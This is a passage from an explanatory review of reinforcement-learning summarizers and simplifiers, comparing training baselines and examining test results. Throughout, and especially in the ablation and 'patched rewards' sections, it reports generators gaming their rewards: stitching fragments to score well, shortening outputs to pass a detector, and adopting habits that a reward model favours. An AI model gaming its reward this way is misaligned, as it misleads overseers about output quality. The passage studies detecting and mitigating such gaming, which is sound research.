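If all four texts contain a new name, every $R_j$ is 0, so $\bar{R}$ and each difference are also 0. The loss is then 0 whatever probabilities the generator gave to the words, so its gradient is 0 and the generator learns nothing from the paragraph. Unlike the Summary Loop's fixed penalty, the multiplied reward at least avoids reinforcing the better of several faulty texts.

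One clean sample restores the signal, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. If 90% of a generator's texts break a rule, two independent samples include at least one clean text 19% of the time, and eight do 57% of the time.

Laban and colleagues compared ordinary SCST with k-SCST using groups of 4, 6 and 8 samples. They trained 24 generators, six in each setting, because results in reinforcement learning vary from run to run. Larger groups led to higher average rewards and less variation. The researchers used 8 samples in their final models, the most that would fit in their graphics card's memory.

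The comparison shows that k-SCST raises the reward more effectively, but not that it produces better text, since a generator can also raise the reward by exploiting a loophole. The comparison also changes the number of samples and the baseline at the same time.

A year earlier, in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) had tested the effect of the baseline alone in image captioning, sampling five captions per image for both methods. Comparing each caption with the average of the other four, instead of with a greedy caption, raised the best model's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6. Another model scored slightly lower with one other sample as the baseline (122.1) than with the greedy caption (122.7). The group average is therefore a good baseline if the group is large enough.

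### The same baseline in RLOO and GRPO

Luo traced this baseline to work by Mnih and Rezende in 2016. In language-model training, it is now called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied RLOO to learning from human preferences and credited it to Kool and colleagues (2019). *Keep it Simple* cites none of this earlier work and presents k-SCST as an extension of SCST.

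The only difference in the baseline is that k-SCST includes a text's own reward in the average, while RLOO leaves it out. This turns out to matter very little, because

$$R_j - \bar{R} = \frac{k-1}{k}\left(R_j - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i \neq j} R_i\right)$$

In the example above, sample A's reward is 0.267 higher than the average of the other three, and three quarters of that is the 0.20 in the table. Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the two methods change the generator in the same direction and differ only in step size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving a text's own reward out of the average keeps the estimate unbiased. By this equation, the bias in k-SCST is only a constant scale, which a different learning rate can correct.

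Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, also subtracts the group's average, calculated there from 64 answers to each question. It adds three things:

- It divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The four differences in the example become about 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. If all four rewards were ten times smaller, GRPO would still give these values, while the differences in k-SCST would shrink tenfold. This could matter for a product of many scores, which is often small.
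- It clips the update, which limits the incentive to move a word's probability far from what it was when the model wrote the samples.
- It penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. *Keep it Simple* has no such penalty and relies on its fluency scores to keep the text readable.

Researchers still compare samples with their group. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents RLOO and GRPO, which both do this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers now switch off the penalty for drifting from the reference model when they train models to reason. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also switches off this penalty when training models to solve mathematics problems with tools, and scores their answers with a rule-based program. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the differences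 are zero, as they are when all eight simplifications fail a guardrail.

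## Test results and the failures that remained

In the finished Summary Loop generators, 2% of summaries repeated a three-word sequence, 5% lacked an end marker and 2.5% followed an overused frame. Laban and colleagues cite these low rates as evidence that the guardrails are "simple and effective". The researchers had seen each fault during training, so the rules addressed real problems. But neither paper reports results for a generator trained without its guardrails, and *Keep it Simple* doesn't report how often its two rules fired, so we don't know how much the rules reduced the faults.

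The 2% is also hard to reconcile with the six summaries printed in the Summary Loop paper's appendix, three of which would lose points under the published rule. One, about a wine gadget, has "Oak Bottle promises" in two successive sentences. Another, about weddings, repeats both "study showed that" and "couples are opting". The third is the Ed Miliband summary. Laban and colleagues chose the six to illustrate editing techniques and errors, so they are not a random sample, but half is still far more than 2%. The 2% may be an average that includes the 10-word generator, which has little room to repeat anything, or the training code may have applied a looser rule than the paper describes.

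The online documentation for the released 24-word generator includes a sample run on an article about boulder tracks on Mars. One of the four candidate summaries gets stuck in a loop: "the tracks discovered by scientists exploring the tracks discovered by scientists exploring". This example is weak evidence of how often the generator loops, because the summary ranks only third and the sample code uses beam search, which develops several likely texts side by side, whereas the generator trained on greedy and sampled texts.

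The top-ranked candidate has a different fault. It stops mid-sentence, at "Yes, and". The sample code prints only the text before the end marker and fails if there isn't one, so the generator apparently put a marker after a fragment, which the finish-your-sentence rule allows.

### The Summary Loop against other summarizers

On the CNN/Daily Mail test articles, the Summary Loop, which was trained without human summaries, scored 37.7 on ROUGE-1. TextRank, an older method that picks out an article's most central sentences, scored 35.2, and GPT-2 without further training scored 29.3. Systems trained on human summaries mostly did better. Pointer-Generator with Coverage scored 39.5, Bottom-Up 41.2 and the large version of PEGASUS 44.1. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3, but those summaries averaged 84 words, compared with the Summary Loop's 47.

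The generator's summaries scored higher than human ones on the generator's training reward, averaging 0.404 for coverage and 0.627 for fluency, against 0.392 and 0.612. They were also about 11 words shorter.

Laban then read 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had produced each one. He marked a summary as inaccurate if it contradicted the article and as ungrammatical if any sentence was badly constructed.

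| System | Fluency score | Ungrammatical | Coverage score | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGC | 0.508 | 7% | 0.377 | 11% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% | 0.378 | 31% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% | 0.404 | 24% |

The fluency score ranks the three systems in the reverse order of their grammatical quality. With 200 summaries per system, the differences between the Summary Loop and Bottom-Up could be due to chance, but PGC was clearly better on both kinds of error. One reader, who had also designed one of the systems, made the judgments. Reading blind removes the most obvious bias, but a system that copies whole sentences is not hard to recognize.

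PGC copied a great deal, which helps to explain its accuracy. The passages it took from the article averaged 25.2 words, compared with 14.8 for Bottom-Up, 7.8 for the Summary Loop and 4.2 for human writers. Laban also counted four kinds of editing, such as shortening a sentence or merging two. He found 425 instances in the Summary Loop's summaries, nearly three times the 148 in PGC's. The Summary Loop was less reliable when it edited, as 59% of its edits were in summaries free of errors, compared with 72% of PGC's.

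In one article, a survey finds that religious services have fallen out of favour with British couples. The Summary Loop's summary was that couples "are opting for religious ceremonies". Neither the reward nor the guardrails check for contradictions like this.

Still, the generator had learned something useful about summarizing. Laban and colleagues gave it further supervised training on 28,000 human summaries, a tenth of the CNN/Daily Mail collection, and it scored 38.7 on ROUGE-1. Plain GPT-2 scored 38.4 after training on the whole collection. A generator that had only learned to exploit the reward would be unlikely to do as well with so much less data.

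### Keep it Simple on the automatic measures

Laban and colleagues tested Keep it Simple on 500 Newsela paragraphs. It lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of every paragraph, while Newsela's human editors lowered it for 87%. Since the reward includes the Flesch-Kincaid formula, this mainly shows that the training worked. Lexile, a commercial readability measure, is a better test because its code is not public, so the researchers could not train on it. They entered the texts by hand on the Lexile website and found that the generator improved the score of 72% of the paragraphs, compared with 79% for the human editors.

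ACCESS 90, a rival trained on pairs of sentences, drops 29 points between Flesch-Kincaid and Lexile, from 93% to 64%, although its training did not reward a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade the way Keep it Simple's did. Keep it Simple's own 28-point drop therefore shouldn't be treated as the extent of its exploitation. Lexile seems to be harder for most systems to improve, and Keep it Simple did better on it than any rival.

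In its abstract, Keep it Simple also claims a lead of "more than 4 SARI points" over strong supervised systems. SARI measures how closely the words a simplification keeps, deletes and adds match those a human kept, deleted and added when simplifying the same text. Keep it Simple scored 0.709, or 70.9 points. That is 4.3 points ahead of ACCESS with its default settings, but only 3.5 ahead of ACCESS 90, the best supervised system in the test, so the lead is smaller than the abstract claims. The closest system overall, the unsupervised Unsup NTS, was 3.2 points behind.

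The simplifications also lost content. Their average coverage was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the human versions, and they were shorter.

### The generator that wrote fragments

For their ablation study, Laban and colleagues trained three more generators, each without one of the main parts of the reward. BLEU, in the table below, measures how many of the output's word sequences also appear in the human-written version.

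| Reward | SARI | BLEU | Lower Flesch-Kincaid grade | Lower Lexile grade | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.709 | 0.526 | 100% | 72% | 0.636 |
| No fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 99% | 95% | 0.901 |
| No salience | 0.695 | 0.591 | 100% | 65% | 0.701 |
| No simplicity | 0.672 | 0.617 | 51% | 23% | 0.809 |

The model trained without a fluency score is the best simplifier by these numbers, but its version of the Mars paragraph begins "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone" and continues in the same way. The generator had learned to insert misplaced full stops while keeping most of the original words, which kept coverage high. The guardrails were presumably still on, but they probably missed the fragments because these are the right length and contain no new names.

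The main text of Keep it Simple states that each ablation lowers an evaluation metric, "confirming that all three components are necessary". Removing the fluency component lowers only the Flesch-Kincaid measure, from 100% to 99%. An appendix calls the result surprising and explains that the generator joined high-scoring phrases together, which exposes a limitation of BLEU and SARI. That explanation is convincing, but it undermines the claim in the main text. Reading the output can confirm the need for fluency, but metrics that give fragments higher scores cannot. The Salesforce researchers had the same problem with ROUGE when their highest-scoring summaries were barely readable.

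The evidence for salience is mixed too. Without the salience score, coverage rose from 0.636 to 0.701, probably because the output was about as long as the original, whereas the full model's was 15% shorter. SARI and Lexile got slightly worse. The ablations clearly support only the simplicity score. The paper also describes only one generator per ablation, whereas the k-SCST comparison used six per setting.

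### How fast people read the simplified texts

Laban and colleagues also tested whether the simplifications helped readers. In December 2020, they recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to read news texts of about 200 words and answer five multiple-choice questions on each. Participants had to resubmit their answers until all were correct. Each of the four documents had five versions: the original, the Newsela rewrite and the outputs of three systems. The researchers removed submissions with ten or more retries, which suggested guessing, and kept the remaining 244.

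| Version | Average time (seconds) | Length relative to original | Length-adjusted speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newsela rewrite | 163.3 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| ACCESS | 188.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 trained on Newsela pairs | 161.0 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Keep it Simple | 142.6 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Readers of the Keep it Simple versions finished 18% sooner than readers of the originals, a statistically significant difference. They also needed slightly fewer attempts (4.10 versus 4.23), so they weren't saving time by answering carelessly.

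Part of the time saved came from having less to read. For the last column, the researchers estimated how long an original text of the same length would have taken and divided that by the actual time. The published figures are consistent with an estimate proportional to length, which means a text 13% shorter than the original should take about 151 seconds. About 23 of the 31 seconds saved would then be due to length and about 8 to easier language. The human rewrites did better by this measure because they were longer than the originals but still took less time.

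However, the adjustment probably understates the benefit of Keep it Simple's simpler language. The researchers found a correlation of only 0.09 between length and time, and answering five questions takes a while even when the text is short. The true benefit is likely somewhere between the two figures.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on one document. For a text about an iceberg, the average time fell from 208 seconds with the original to 119 with the Keep it Simple version, and readers of every other simplified version were also much faster. Without that text, the overall saving falls from 18% to about 7%. Only 12 to 14 people read each original or Keep it Simple version, so a few slow readers could shift an average considerably.

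On a text about summer camps run by libraries in St. Louis, the Keep it Simple readers were slightly slower, at 171 seconds against 167. A figure caption in the paper gives 136 and 160 seconds for what appears to be the same text. The original text says that of 70 planned camps, "54 were held virtually". The Keep it Simple version says "54 were held mostly", which makes no sense, and one of the questions was how many camps had taken place. The inaccuracy guardrail could not detect this error because "mostly" is not a name.

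The reward may not have caused this error, because GPT-2 trained on the Newsela pairs without a reward produced the same phrase. Before the pandemic, "virtually" often meant "almost". Both generators started from a GPT-2 trained on text from 2019 or earlier, so "mostly" may have been a reasonable synonym in that text. The reward didn't correct the mistake, and the word score favors more common words. Laban and colleagues call their inaccuracy check "rudimentary" and acknowledge that the trained generators still produce false statements, but they don't measure how often.

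### Debugging the reward, and a detector for false statements

In the conclusion of his thesis, Laban writes that text generators trained with reinforcement learning "tend to find shortcuts". He attributes much of the success of both projects to repeatedly debugging and improving the reward, and gives the guardrails as one example. He enjoyed trying to outmaneuver the generators and was sometimes "surprised and even amused" by what they produced. For Keep it Simple alone, the team ran about 200 experiments, each taking a week on average.

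The rewards were also closely fitted to English news. When Laban tried the Summary Loop on Estonian and Keep it Simple on legal texts, the rewards had limited success and needed adapting.

False statements were the largest problem remaining in both papers, and Laban tried to address them with SummaC, a detector he built later in his doctorate. It compares the sentences of the output with those of the original, using a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In what he calls basic experiments, he added its score to the Keep it Simple reward, and average consistency rose from about 0.25 to about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the generator made more conservative changes and no longer rewrote whole sentences, which made it easier to avoid contradicting the original. The thesis gives no human ratings for these outputs, and the score that improved was the one in the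 reward, so it isn't known how much more accurate they were.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collected human ratings for a similar reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They started with a summarizer trained on BBC articles and rewarded it when a detector judged that its summary followed from the article. They also penalized it for moving far from the starting model, a safeguard that Laban's generators lacked. The share of summaries that passed the detector rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters judged each system's summaries of 100 articles, and the share they found fully supported by the article rose from 27.3% to 56.6%.

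Both gains are about 30 percentage points, so the summarizer had not simply learned to fool the detector. But human raters still failed more than 40% of the final summaries, and the detector missed most of those errors. They were typically small additions, such as a person's job title that the article didn't mention. As Roit and colleagues point out, training cannot remove errors that the reward doesn't detect.

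Their summarizer also became more cautious, but unlike Laban's, it copied only slightly more and left out details. Of 60 summaries whose pass or fail result from the detector changed during training, 27 had lost a detail such as a place or a cause. A much smaller version of the summarizer, with 220 million parameters instead of 11 billion, exploited the reward outright by writing summaries about half the length of the human ones. Laban's generators were much closer in size to the small version.

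### Later tests of patched rewards

Laban's papers don't compare training with and without penalties, but more recent experiments do. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained two language models of 3 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice medical questions. The models had to reason in a marked section before answering. Some responses stated the answer in that section without reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside it. The researchers subtracted a penalty for each fault and measured how often both occurred.

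| Model and questions | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset as training | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen, same dataset as training | 23% | 5% |
| Llama, different dataset | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, different dataset | 45% | 20% |

The penalties clearly helped on familiar questions, although Llama had shown the faults in only 3% of its answers before any of this training. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen improved and Llama got slightly worse. Each test used only 200 questions, so the small differences may be noise. Bin Tarek and Beheshti detected the faults with the same rules they used for the penalties, so these rates would not have captured a new way of exploiting the reward.

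Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the kind of debugging that Laban did by hand. They trained a language model to write replies as a clinical counselor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a second language model checked 32 replies for undesirable habits that the reward seemed to encourage, and could write a new penalty. A third model checked every reply against the current list of penalties and deducted 0.5 for each match. Penalties that no longer matched any replies dropped off the list.

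Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When the researchers trained a model to write stories, nearly all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Readers can notice these habits, like the Summary Loop's "X talks with Y about the Z", only by comparing many texts.

Baldo and colleagues used a separate benchmark for mental health conversations to test whether the penalties improved the replies overall. Without penalties, the model's score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising. With penalties, the score peaked higher, at 3.92, and fell less, to 3.80. The rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, much as repetition and unfinished sentences did in the Summary Loop. The list of penalties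 also tended to grow.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies to its training data, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed a known habit. They then retrained the counselor from the start. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, because the counselor had again learned habits that exploited the reward model, most of them new.
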